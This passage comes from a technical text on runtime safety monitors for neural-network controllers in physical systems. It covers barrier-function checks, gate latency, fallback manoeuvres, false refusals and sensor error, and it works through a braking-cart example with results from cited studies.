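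Certified control leaves perception to the main controller, and the monitor checks only the signed sensor readings it receives. The size of the smallest obstacle the lidar check can rule out depends on the gaps it permits between points. Chow and colleagues used settings that rule out obstacles wider than 3.5 cm at a distance of 3.7 m, or wider than 90 cm at 96 m, the stopping distance at 70 mph. At that distance the check can rule out a car but not a motorcycle. Smaller gaps would require more points, which would take longer to check.

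A test of this approach used a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow. When the road behind the confetti was clear, the monitor accepted the evidence and let the car continue. The controller was then altered to mistake thin plastic cables, which represented fallen branches, for snow and discard their reflections. This left a gap in the evidence, so the monitor blocked the car. The monitor's lidar check took 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the controller, so it is far easier to verify.

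Camera evidence was less convincing. The controller sent an image and the lane lines it had found, and the monitor checked that the lines were parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. On recorded drives, the monitor caught several errors by openpilot, an open-source driving system, but it also rejected correct lines where the paint had faded or other cars hid the road.

In another test, the researchers taped one lane line to a raised platform to imitate the bright streaks on concrete barriers that have misled some cars. The monitor rejected the line because lidar points showed that it was not on the ground. However, the program that locates the ground is too complex to verify easily, and the monitor had to rely on its result.

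This kind of check doesn't require a proof about the perception network. If the evidence is sufficient, the network's errors cannot cause an accident. The check still relies on the sensors, because a signature proves where a reading came from but not that it is accurate. Lidar measures only shape and size, so the monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock.

More recent systems apply the same division between proposing and checking to planned movements. *Planning to Stop* (2026) mentions gatekeeper, which accepts a planned path only if a safe backup manoeuvre is available. The paper's own method checks a complete movement that ends in a stop, with emergency braking as the fallback if something goes wrong before then.

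### Checking a barrier function while the machine runs

When a barrier function is itself a neural network, proving it valid for every state can take too long. But a machine visits only a tiny part of its state space. With six state variables and ten grid points for each, a full check covers a million points, whereas a check along one path might need only ten. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu therefore verify the function during operation, and only in the region the machine could reach soon (*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, 2025).

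At every step, the monitor uses the current state and the known limits on the commands to compute all the states the machine could reach within a set time. If none of them is unsafe, it does nothing more. Otherwise, it finds where the barrier function crosses zero between the current state and the unsafe one, and checks the barrier conditions there, one linear region of the ReLU network at a time. If a condition fails, it triggers the fallback. The monitor needs no access to the controller, but a certified bound on the controller's commands could make the set of reachable states smaller and the check faster.

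The monitor was tested in a simulation of one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a new command every 0.1 s. For a barrier function with eight layers of 16 units, a conventional verifier had not finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 ms per step on average for every network, even when checking 200 steps ahead. For the eight-layer network, it found violations in 5 of 323 runs when checking 40 steps ahead, and in 164 runs when checking 200 steps ahead.

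A longer look-ahead therefore finds more faults in the barrier function, though not all of them would have mattered, since the satellite might never have reached the states where they occur. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that the check slows down near the edge of the safe region, where the monitor has more regions to examine. A quick answer matters most there, because if the machine is already very close to the edge, the warning may come too late for the fallback to work.

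### The time available for a decision

The machine keeps moving while the gate runs its check, so the check uses up some of the distance the gate is meant to protect. The table converts reported run times into the distance the cart covers at 4 m/s. The run times come from different computers, so the comparison is only rough.

| Check | Source | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum's distance from instability | Nesti and colleagues | Under 0.0004 ms | 0.002 mm |
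| CARRL, balancing a pole | Everett and colleagues | 0.68 ms | 3 mm |
| CARRL, avoiding a pedestrian | Everett and colleagues | 1.85 ms | 7 mm |
| Barrier function, looking ahead | Henzinger and colleagues | Under 16 ms | Up to 64 mm |
| Lane lines in a camera image | Chow and colleagues | 180 ms | 720 mm |

At a reading of 3.40 m, the cart passes the recoverability test with 22 mm to spare. It would travel less than that during CARRL's calculations but more during the look-ahead check, and the lane check takes longer than the cart's whole cycle. A designer who wants to use a slow check must add the distance the cart covers during it to the stopping condition. For a 16 ms check, this raises the shortest acceptable reading at 4 m/s from 3.378 m to about 3.44 m. Henzinger and colleagues handle the delay by looking two steps further ahead than the fallback requires, so each result is ready before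 the previous one expires.

The time limit applies to every cycle, so the longest time matters rather than the average. In 10,000 measurements on the pendulum, the complete cycle, including the network and the communication between the virtual machines, took between 0.29 and 3.98 ms, against a limit of 4 ms. These measurements don't prove that a cycle can never exceed the limit, so the design needs the rule that a late command counts as a refusal.

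A gate can calculate how long the plant can continue before the fallback has to act, instead of checking whether a command is safe. In *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026), the gate triggers the fallback as soon as the verified time left is no longer than one sampling period. At 3.30 m and a steady 4 m/s, the cart has 0.158 s left, so it can continue for one more cycle of 0.1 s. At the next step it has 0.058 s left and must brake at once. The guarantee assumes that switching takes no time and that engineers have already proved that the fallback works from every state in which the gate might trigger it.

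## What happens when the gate refuses

When the gate refuses a command, the plant keeps moving and something still has to control it. If the cart's gate discarded the network's command and sent 0 to the motor, the cart would roll on at 4 m/s and hit the wall. The gate has to substitute another command, and the safety case has to show that the substitute is safe.

### The condition for a safe refusal

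The fallback must keep the plant in the safe set from then on, whichever state the plant is in when the gate refuses. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives a way to check this by running the fallback forward from a state for a fixed number of steps. The state is recoverable if no accident occurs during the run and the run ends in a terminal set, which is a set of accident-free states that the plant cannot leave under the fallback. One step later the plant is still in a recoverable state, because the rest of the run is unchanged and any further steps stay in the terminal set. The fallback can therefore continue for as long as necessary.

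For the cart, the terminal set contains the states in which it stands still short of the wall. Full braking from 4 m/s gets it there within 14 steps. Braking this way keeps the margin d − v²/6 constant, so if the gate refuses at 4 m/s and a true distance of 3.20 m, the cart stops 0.533 m from the wall. If the cart starts in the recoverable set, the gate passes only commands that keep it there, so the condition holds at every refusal.

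The condition depends on the fallback. If the fallback braked at only 1.5 m/s², the cart would need 5.33 m to stop from 4 m/s, and a refusal at 3.20 m would come too late. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* therefore gives each fallback its own set of safe states.

### Plants that cannot simply stop

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes a safe stop as a form of recovery that involves more than suppressing the current action. For example, a reaction might release 50 kW in a tank holding 1,000 kg of a watery mixture. If the gate blocks a command and the coolant valve closes, the mixture warms by about 0.7 °C a minute and uses up a 20 °C margin in 28 minutes. The fallback has to open the valve, and the pump needs power and coolant for as long as the reaction continues.

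On a motorway, full braking can cause a collision. Suppose a car at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² while another follows 30 m behind at the same speed. If the second driver takes 1.5 s to react, the second car travels 45 m before it also brakes at 8 m/s², so it hits the first. The first car could just avoid this by braking at 6.3 m/s², but it would then need 71 m of clear road ahead instead of 56 m. Even after a successful stop, a car in a live lane is in danger. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires a fail-safe manoeuvre to reach a minimal-risk condition, such as standing on the hard shoulder, within a finite time and to stay safe on the way.

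A vehicle also needs a path to follow if its planner misses a deadline. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) offers three options: the planner's latest unfinished path if it passes a safety check, the unused part of the previous path, or a separate path that stops inside the permitted driving area.

Unlike an aeroplane, a drone can stop and hover, but this may not help if its cameras aren't working. In *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages*, Zhang and Jiao (2026) simulated a drone that navigated by cameras and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. When the images disappeared for 8 s, a drone that hovered and waited completed 93 of 96 flights. When they disappeared along a 1.35 m stretch of the route, it completed none, because it stopped inside that stretch and the images never returned. Thirteen of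 these flights ended in a serious failure, such as straying more than 2 m from the commanded position.

When the images stop, the drone cannot tell whether the blackout is timed or limited to a dark stretch of the route. Zhang and Jiao's fallback brakes the drone and then backs it up by at most about half a metre, to where the cameras last worked. If the images return there, the drone crosses the dark stretch on its next attempt. If they don't, it waits and then continues. Using a map made before the blackout, the drone completed 93 flights with timed blackouts and 85 with dark stretches, out of 192 flights in total. One flight failed seriously, and the typical delay was 9 to 13 s.

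A fallback can also bring a plant back to a safe course without stopping it. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, certify a tube of states around a course that a trusted controller follows. If the controller takes over inside the tube at time τ, the distance D from the course shrinks at a guaranteed rate γ:

D(t) ≤ e^(−γ(t−τ)) D(τ).

With γ = 0.5 per second, for example, the distance halves every 1.4 s. The distance D is specially constructed to combine errors in position, speed and the other state variables. The whole tube must lie in the safe set, and the trusted controller must never need more force than the actuators can deliver. The proof requires the model of the plant to be accurate only under the trusted controller. Berrueta and colleagues tested the method on a full-size racing car in the rain, and it repeatedly recovered the car from an aggressive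 line at the limit of its grip.

### A fallback that uses the faulty sensor

Suppose the cart's fallback were gentler than full braking: it reads the distance and brakes just hard enough to stop 0.5 m from the wall. The cart is 3.20 m away at 4 m/s, but the sensor has failed and reads 4.20 m. The fallback brakes at 2.16 m/s² instead of the 2.96 m/s² needed, and the cart hits the wall at about 1.5 m/s. This happens even if a separate device has detected the fault and made the gate refuse. Full braking doesn't use the distance reading, so it would stop the cart 0.53 m from the wall.

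The gate may fail for the same reason. A reading of 4.20 m would not cause it to refuse, so even a perfect fallback would not be triggered. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a shared failure in sensing, modelling or timing can invalidate both the permission to act and the fallback.

Duplicating a component does not protect against a fault that both copies share. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) report in *GURU* that software faults are the main concern among such shared faults in digital control systems for nuclear plants. The established defence is to use components of different designs.

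Another precaution is to choose the fallback based on which sensors still work. The racing vehicle in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) makes an emergency stop if it loses its inertial sensor, its wheel-speed data or both of its position sources (satellite and lidar). If it loses only a dedicated speed sensor, it continues in a degraded mode.

### Fallback-safe model predictive control

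*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) includes the loss of a sensor in the control problem. A neural network estimates the plant's state from camera images. Simpler sensors provide a measurement y = g(x) that stays accurate if the network fails but does not reveal the full state. An aircraft's wheel sensors, for example, give its speed but not its position on the runway.

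The method needs a recovery set X_R, in which a policy π can keep the plant safe using y alone:

f(x, π(g(x)), w) is in X_R for every x in X_R and every disturbance w of the stated size.

For a drone, the recovery set could be the states in which it has landed in a field with its motors off. Once landed, it doesn't need to detect obstacles.

At every step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback plan may use only y. It must keep the plant in the safe set and bring it to the recovery set for every disturbance and every error in the network's estimate up to a chosen limit. Both plans must begin with the same command, so if a monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the plant has already carried out the first command of the stored fallback plan and can continue with the rest. The fallback plan uses no estimate made after the alarm.

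The cart's gate applies the same principle by passing a command only if full braking would still work afterwards. If there is no alarm, the rest of the old fallback plan plus one step of the recovery policy forms a valid new plan. The controller therefore always has a plan, if it had one at the start and the estimation error stayed within the limit until the alarm. A higher limit makes normal driving more cautious, while a lower one triggers the fallback more often.

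The monitor uses an anomaly score, which tends to be high for unfamiliar images but guarantees nothing by itself. To calibrate it, Sinha and colleagues record runs in which the true state is known. They find the first step in each run at which the error exceeded the limit and store the score from that step. In use, the monitor raises an alarm unless nearly all of the stored scores are higher than the current one. With n stored faults and a tolerance δ, conformal prediction, a statistical method, guarantees that the monitor misses a fault with probability at most

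δ + 1/(n + 1),

if operating conditions match those of the recordings. A total risk of 10% requires at least ten recorded faults, whereas a risk of 1 in 10,000 requires 10,000. The method is therefore practical for modest guarantees, but not for the failure rates that aviation demands.

Sinha and colleagues tested the complete system on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. They had trained its network on 40,000 images from clear mornings. With an ordinary controller, the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs in which rain began after 20 s. The new controller had to keep the aircraft within 6 m of the centre line, and its fallback was to brake to a stop. They calibrated it on 100 runs and tested it on 900 more in varying weather. With the total risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the permitted area. In more than 80% of the runs that triggered the fallback, the aircraft would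 have failed without it. False alarms were rare even with the total risk set at 5%.

Two quadrotor simulations tested the planning, assuming a perfect monitor. In the first, the drone lost its vision while landing. The new controller flew it up into open space, while a controller without a fallback plan crashed it. In the second, the drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. With the new controller, it kept a landing place on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed only when it had a plan for landing on the far side. With a controller that started looking for a fallback only after the failure, it came down on the road. The drone therefore has to fly differently even in normal operation to keep a fallback available.

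The method does not allow a return to normal operation after an alarm, so one false alarm ends the journey. It also assumes that the remaining sensors are always accurate.

### Finding fallbacks during operation

In a city, nobody can list every safe landing place in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha et al., 2025) presents FORTRESS, which looks for safe landing places during normal flight. A vision-language model marks places that match a description such as "empty flat roof", taking 5.8 s to answer. Other large models list possible dangers, such as heat or people nearby. When a monitor triggers the fallback, the drone checks its surroundings against this list in about 0.01 s and plans a path in 1.28 s on average.

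The cart would cover 5.1 m in 1.28 s, so it could not wait for such a plan. The model also sometimes suggests places next to people or cars. On data from a walking robot, the best version of the danger check averaged 90% accuracy over safe and unsafe scenes, which is useful but far from a proof. Sinha and colleagues' earlier method has a complete plan ready before the alarm.

The gatekeeper method also prepares its plan in advance. According to *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), it searches for the latest moment the vehicle could still switch to its fallback. For a cart that starts 6 m from the wall at 4 m/s and accelerates at 1.5 m/s², with exact readings, that moment is 0.5 s away. If later searches find nothing better, gatekeeper switches when the time left in the last valid plan runs out.

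### The cost of false refusals

A false refusal blocks a command that would have been safe. For example, the cart's gate makes a false refusal at 4 m/s with a reading of 3.30 m if that reading is exact.

Mootz and colleagues measured how often such caution blocked safe actions in a simulation where a planner pushed a ball through a maze containing a block that only the camera could detect. The fallback was to brake. They compared three learned filters, each set to let through about 2% of hazardous actions. The filter that used the planner's own internal representation of the images refused 30% of safe actions. One that shared a representation trained for both planning and safety refused 32%, and one with a separate network trained only on safety refused 16%.

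Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision. The first two filters prevented nearly all collisions, but the ball reached only 39% and 32% of the reachable goals. With the filter that had the separate network, the ball still reached 72%, and 7% of runs ended in a collision.

The planner's representation had lost the block's position, so the filter could not distinguish two scenes that differed only in that position. It had to accept or refuse the action in both. Stricter settings increased the number of safe actions refused. When Mootz and colleagues allowed the first filter to miss only 0.2% of hazards, it refused 67% of safe actions.

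A gate that intervenes more often can produce a worse outcome. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty instructions, such as to skip a required checkpoint. With one collision-avoidance method, the car used the fallback about 50 times per run and completed 40% of its missions, compared with 44% with no gate. With a gate that also checked whether the mission could still succeed, it used the fallback about five times per run and completed 73%. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) calls for developers to report both the collision rate and how often the fallback acts, since a robot can avoid collisions by stopping constantly.

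### Repeated switching and wear

Suppose the cart's gate checks every command afresh. At 3.30 m and 4 m/s, with exact readings, the gate refuses the network's command and brakes for one step. The cart is then slow enough for the network's next command, 0, to pass, so the gate releases the brakes. One step later the cart brakes again for seven steps, coasts for one, and then brakes to a stop. It brakes three times in 1.5 s and stops 0.10 m from the wall. If the gate had kept braking after the first refusal, the cart would have stopped 0.63 m from the wall.

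Rapid switching can destabilise a plant that each controller could stabilise alone. Each controller has its own Lyapunov function, and a switch can leave the plant at a higher value of the new controller's function. If a switch raises this value by a factor of up to μ and the value then decays at a rate λ, switches have to be more than ln(μ)/λ apart. For μ = 4 and λ = 2 per second, that is 0.69 s. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) derives such a minimum waiting time for plants whose dynamics a controller has to learn during operation. A gate can impose the wait only before it returns control to the network, because it must be free to trigger the fallback at any moment.

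Frequent refusals also wear out the brakes that the fallback relies on. At 20 refusals an hour, a cart that runs day and night makes about 175,000 emergency stops a year. If wear reduces its deceleration from 3 to 2.85 m/s², the cart needs an extra 0.14 m to stop from 4 m/s. The gate's calculation is then wrong until someone measures the brakes again.

### Twenty refusals an hour

Even a reliable fallback can fail often if the gate uses it often. Suppose the gate refuses 20 times an hour and the fallback fails once in 10,000 uses:

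20 refusals per hour × 10⁻⁴ failures per refusal = 2 × 10⁻³ failures per hour.

That is one failure every 500 hours, or about every three weeks of continuous operation. This rate is two million times the 10⁻⁹ per hour given earlier for flight control, so it can dominate every other risk in the safety case. The fallback is ten times as reliable per use as the Sizewell B protection system had to be, but it has to act far more often than a reactor protection system does.

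Some failures will do no harm, because the plant was not in danger or there was time to try something else. If only one in a hundred leads to an accident, the accident rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, still 20,000 times the aviation figure. The designer has to justify any such reduction, which would be hard for the cart because its network never brakes, so nothing else will stop it if the brakes fail near the wall.

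To reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 20 refusals an hour, the fallback could fail at most once in 20 billion uses, which no test programme could demonstrate. To meet the same target with the original fallback, the gate could refuse at most once in 100,000 hours, or about every 11 years. Adding a second fallback that also fails once in 10,000 uses would reduce the failure rate to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, but only if the two fail independently.

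Reducing false refusals therefore improves safety as well as convenience. If nine out of ten refusals are false, eliminating those with better sensors or tighter bounds cuts the rate of fallback failures by a factor of ten. However, *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) shows that an attacker can deliberately provoke refusals, so the designer cannot assume they will stay rare and must make the fallback fit for continuous use.

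## Sensor error: what certificates assume and what sensors do

The cart's gate subtracts 0.10 m from every reading before it checks whether the cart can still stop. Even if the certificate, the stopping condition and the fallback are all correct, the cart can still hit the wall if the sensor overstates the distance by more than 0.10 m. For example, at 4 m/s with a reading of 3.40 m, the gate passes a command of 1.5 m/s². If the true distance is 3.25 m, the cart is 0.028 m short of the distance it needs to stop, and it hits the wall at about 0.4 m/s even if it brakes fully from the next step on.

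### The sensor error set

The sensor error set, E, contains the differences between reading and true state that the safety argument assumes can occur. For the cart, the reading y is the true distance d plus an error e:

y = d + e, with e in E = [−0.10, 0.10] m.

The same formula can describe both E and a certificate's perturbation set, so the two are easy to confuse. The designer chooses the perturbation set, and a verifier proves a property of the network's output over it. E is a claim about a physical device, which only measurements can support. A certificate around the reading covers the network's output at the true distance only if the perturbation set includes every error in E.

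Real sensor errors do not stay within a fixed interval. Random noise has no largest value, a bias stays the same for hours, and drift grows with time or distance. Readings can also go missing. A sensor can even measure the wrong object. For example, a laser sensor's light can pass through a glass door, so the sensor returns the distance to the wall behind it. That error can be several metres, which is too large for any usefully narrow interval to contain.

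### How much Gaussian noise a limit covers

Suppose the cart's sensor has Gaussian noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 m. The limit of 0.10 m is then two standard deviations, the setting that Everett and colleagues suggested for CARRL, and it covers 95.4% of readings. At ten readings a second, about 27 of the 600 readings each minute fall outside the limit, and about half of those are too long, which is the dangerous direction. Most do no harm because the cart is usually far enough from the wall. But the safety case relies on the error never exceeding 0.10 m, and the error exceeds that limit about once every two seconds.

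Suppose the designer wants the chance of any violation to stay below one in a million per hour. An hour has 36,000 readings, so each may fall outside the limit with a probability of at most

10⁻⁶ / 36,000 = 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹.

This is enough even if the errors are correlated, because the chance of at least one violation cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances. Gaussian noise requires a limit of about 6.7 standard deviations, or 0.33 m. The effect on the gate seems small, since the shortest reading at which it passes 1.5 m/s² rises only from 3.378 to 3.61 m.

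However, the 0.33 m depends on the far tail of the error distribution, which nobody has measured. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, confirming it with 95% confidence would take 1.1 × 10¹¹ readings without a violation, or about 340 years at ten a second. If the designer knows only the mean and standard deviation, Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution shape, gives a limit of 190,000 standard deviations, or 9.5 km. The whole difference between 9.5 km and 0.33 m comes from assuming a Gaussian shape. Real sensors also have rare faults that the Gaussian formula leaves out. If one reading in 100,000 is a stray reflection from some other object, the cart receives one about every three hours.

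Machines with more sensors need wider limits on each one. If ten independent channels each have a limit of two standard deviations, all ten are inside their limits only 63% of the time. Raising that to 95.4% requires a limit of 2.8 standard deviations per channel, and the larger perturbation set makes the certificate harder to obtain.

### Bias, drift and missing readings

If a mechanic remounts the sensor 0.10 m further back on the cart, every reading becomes 0.10 m too long. Half of all readings then have errors above the 0.10 m limit, and errors exceed even the 0.33 m limit more than once a day, instead of once in a million hours. Averaging 25 readings from a stationary cart reduces the standard deviation to 0.01 m but leaves the full bias. To find the bias, someone has to compare the sensor with an independent measurement, such as the known distance from a charging station to the wall.

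Drift eventually exceeds any constant limit on sensor error. In the tests in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, a four-legged robot estimated its position from its own motion and joint sensors, and consistently underestimated the distance it had walked, by up to 18%. If the cart had an 18% error of this kind, then after driving 3 m toward the wall it would appear to be 0.54 m further from the wall than it was.

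The relationship between a signal and its meaning can also drift. Kim and Parker Jones (2025), in *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics*, trained four models to decode robot commands from the brain signals of nine people. Average accuracy fell from 55.6% on validation data to 32.8% on test data, where guessing would score 25%. The models' average confidence was 61%, so it did not reflect how inaccurate they had become.

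When a reading is missing, software often reuses the previous one. At 4 m/s, a one-cycle-old reading overstates the distance by 0.4 m, which is more than the 6.7-standard-deviation limit. The gate can subtract the distance travelled since the last reading or treat the missing reading as a refusal. Neither works if the sensor freezes and keeps sending its last value as if it were new.

All these errors are correlated in time, which matters as much as their size. With independent Gaussian noise, ten consecutive readings would each be more than 0.10 m too long about once in 85 million years, whereas a bias of 0.4 m produces such a run almost every second.

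### Errors in camera images

Suppose a camera adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in an image, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about two and a half brightness levels, which a person would hardly notice. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, the ℓ2 norm of this noise is about

0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.9.

Cohen and colleagues correctly certified 49% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. Their formula shows why the radius is hard to raise to 3.9. If the winning class has a probability of 0.99, the smoothing noise would need a standard deviation of 1.7, which is more than the whole range from black to white and would leave little of the picture visible.

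Certificates that limit the change in each colour value have the same problem. Kaulen's image classifiers reached 35% certified accuracy for changes of up to 8/255 per value, but the same camera noise would change about five of the 3,072 values in one of their small images by more than that.

Ordinary camera noise does not necessarily fool the network, because a certificate guards against the worst direction of change and random noise is spread over all directions. For a linear function of the image whose weights have an ℓ2 norm of 1, the noise typically changes the output by 0.01, whereas the worst change of the same length changes it by 3.9. A designer worried only about random noise learns more by adding such noise to recorded images and counting the errors than from a certificate.

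Changes in lighting and camera position are large by any norm. Brightening every value by 0.1 has an ℓ2 norm of 39. If camera movement shifts one vertical edge between black and white by one pixel, 672 values change by 1, and the ℓ2 norm is 26. But a few numbers may be enough to describe such changes. Uniform brightening turns the image x into x + t, with the same t added to every value. A designer can put this formula in front of the network as an extra layer, so that the verifier searches over one input, t, instead of 150,528. Including changes in contrast adds one more input.

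A certificate of this kind proves the property for every change that the formula describes. It assumes that real changes follow the formula, but shadows, glare and overexposed pixels do not. Camera movement is harder to model because the new image depends on the shape of the scene and on what was hidden behind other objects. Proofs on the MetaRoom benchmark cover movements of 0.01 mm, far less than a camera moves in ordinary driving. The taxiing benchmark's image generator avoids this problem only if it can produce the images that the real camera would capture.

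Nobody has a short formula for rain, mud on the lens or an unfamiliar vehicle. In a simulation by Sinha and colleagues, rain caused an aircraft to leave the runway. The alternative is to treat the camera and its network as a single sensor that returns a position, and limit its error in metres. The methods below start from such a limit or try to estimate one.

### Measurement-robust barrier functions

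An ordinary barrier filter requires the margin h to shrink no faster than αh, but it evaluates this condition at the estimated state. If the estimate is too optimistic, so is the filter. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, added a term that covers the difference. Let x̂ be the estimate and ε the largest possible distance between it and the true state. Let A(x) be the rate at which h changes when the command is zero, and B(x)u the change that the command adds. The new condition is

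A(x̂) + B(x̂)u − ε(L_A + L_αh + L_B‖u‖) ≥ −αh(x̂),

where L_A, L_αh and L_B are Lipschitz constants of A, αh and B. Moving from the estimate to the true state can lower A + Bu + αh by at most the term in ε. The condition leaves at least that much room, so the ordinary barrier condition holds at the true state. The term grows with the size of the command because a strong command is riskier when its effect is uncertain.

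For the cart, h = d − v²/6, A = −v and B = −v/3. If the speed is known exactly, neither A nor B depends on the uncertain distance, and the condition becomes

u ≤ 3(α(h − ε)/v − 1).

This is the ordinary filter with ε subtracted from the reading, and the cart's gate already works this way. At 3.30 m and 4 m/s, with α = 5 per second, an ε of 0.10 m raises the required braking from 0.63 to 1.0 m/s². If the speed reading may also be wrong, and the combined error in metres and metres per second is at most 0.10, the required braking rises to about 1.4 m/s².

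A valid barrier function can stop being valid once the sensor is uncertain. If ε is so large that εL_B exceeds the size of B, the error term outweighs the effect of any command, and the plant has to be safe without control. The theorem also puts no limit on the command, but the cart cannot brake harder than 3 m/s². At a reading of 3.30 m, a distance error of 0.7 m would already require harder braking.

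Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. A regression model trained on 800 images estimated the vehicle's position and tilt from a virtual camera. The vehicle left the safe set under the ordinary filter but not under the robust one. In the robust run, the largest estimation error was 0.201, just above the assumed limit of 0.2, so the theorem did not strictly cover that run.

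They also consider how much training data would justify a given ε. In their model, the error at a state is at most

Lγ + s/√N,

where N is the number of training examples within a distance γ, L limits how fast the error can change and s reflects the noise in the labels. With Lγ = 0.05 and s = 0.5, an error limit of 0.10 takes 100 examples near every state in the safe set. They derive such a bound for one class of regression methods, and it does not automatically apply to a neural network.

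Cosner, Singletary and colleagues ran the first hardware test in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021). To account for the motor's limits, they combined the condition with a fallback controller whose motion the computer simulates one second ahead. A Segway drove at 1 m/s towards a line it was not allowed to cross, while a stereo camera estimated its position. With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed on the safe side, but the vehicle crossed the line after 6.7 s. With the robust filter, both the estimate and the vehicle stayed behind the line.

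The researchers set ε to 0.4 m after comparing the camera with a motion-capture system. The guarantee therefore assumes the camera's error will never be larger than it was in those measurements. The guarantee also requires true upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants. Both groups estimated some or all of these by sampling states and taking the steepest slope they found, which can miss a steeper one.

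### When the error limit varies

A constant ε has to cover the largest error of the whole journey. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) avoids this by taking the limit from the position estimator. The paper describes a tracked robot whose estimator combines camera images with motion data and outputs its uncertainty at every step. The method has to assume that this uncertainty is correct, but the uncertainty will be too small if the estimator has a bias it does not model.

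The filter in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) replaces the error limit with two positive constants that the designer chooses. In simulations with a deliberately optimistic estimate, an ordinary filter violated the safety limit, and sufficiently large constants prevented this. But constants that suit one level of error may not suit another. On the tracked robot, a version with fixed constants braked early and strayed further from its path. A version that adjusted the constants to the margin h, but not to the current uncertainty, became unsafe.

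The paper on the four-legged robot compares such filters on a simulated quadrotor, which has 12 state variables and had to fly around an obstacle. Each figure comes from 1,000 flights.

| Filter | Collisions, error level 0.1 | Collisions, error level 0.3 | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed constants of 0.2 | 0% | 15.5% | 0.51 ms |
| Fixed constants of 1.0 | 0% | 3.8% | 0.59 ms |
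| Constants adjusted during flight | 0% | 15.7% | 0.54 ms |
| Command safe for every possible state | 0% | 0% | 45.28 ms |
| Worst case for the drift term only | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| Learned correction | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

The filter that seeks one command for every possible state is slow, and 2 to 3% of its flights ran out of time. The last two rows are the paper's own methods. The first of them uses the condition

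min over possible states s of [A(s) + αh(s)] + B(x̂)u ≥ 0.

The filter takes the worst case for everything that does not depend on the command, but evaluates the command's effect only at the estimate. The robot can therefore still choose to pass an obstacle on the left even if some possible states would favour the right. The remaining risk is that B differs between the estimate and the true state. Once the filter has chosen a command, it can calculate the worst effect of that difference. If the condition holds by a margin at least that large, the command satisfies the barrier condition for every possible state. Otherwise, the filter has no proof that it does.

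The learned version trains a network to imitate this worst-case correction and then to reduce it where simulated flights have more safety margin than they need. This version has no formal guarantee. On the four-legged robot, the researchers added a 15 cm bias to the natural drift. The robot hit an obstacle in three of ten runs with an ordinary filter and in none of ten with the learned one. Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence, because they rule out only failure rates above 26% with 95% confidence. The researchers had also set the error limit to cover the drift they had measured and the bias they had added, which would not be known for a robot in service.

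### Verifying the whole loop under sensor error

Reachability analysis can include sensor error by treating it as another disturbance. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) combine the sensor, the estimator and a fixed controller into one system whose only outside inputs are the errors and physical disturbances. For every state on a grid, a program works backwards in time to find how close the plant could come to an accident if an adversary chose the error at every moment. The state is safe if the plant would still avoid an accident. The adversary may keep the error constant or vary it, so the result covers bias and correlated noise within the assumed error limit.

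They applied this to an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s with a camera on its wing. A network estimated the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and the aircraft had to stay within 10 m of the centre line for 20 s. They measured the network's errors on images from a flight simulator and drew a box around a chosen share of them. The proof succeeded for boxes that covered up to 99.68% of the errors. At 99.7%, the controller was no longer safe with its original two steering constants, but it was safe with other values.

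At 99.68% coverage, 47% of 20-second runs would contain at least one image outside the box if the camera delivered ten images a second and the errors were independent. The proof does not cover such an image, though it might well be harmless. Camera errors on a real runway could also be larger than those in the simulator.

The same method can handle an error that grows. Lin and colleagues simulated a rover that navigates by camera in the dark, where its error grows by up to 0.1 m per second in each direction. Turning on its headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. The program calculated how long the rover could safely drive in the dark from each state, so it needed to switch on the lights only when that time ran out. The researchers also simulated 10,000 runs with random errors for each state, but these missed many of the unsafe states that the analysis found.

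These results still assume that someone knows the error limit, or how fast it grows. They also need a plant model with few state variables, because the grid had 100 points along each axis.

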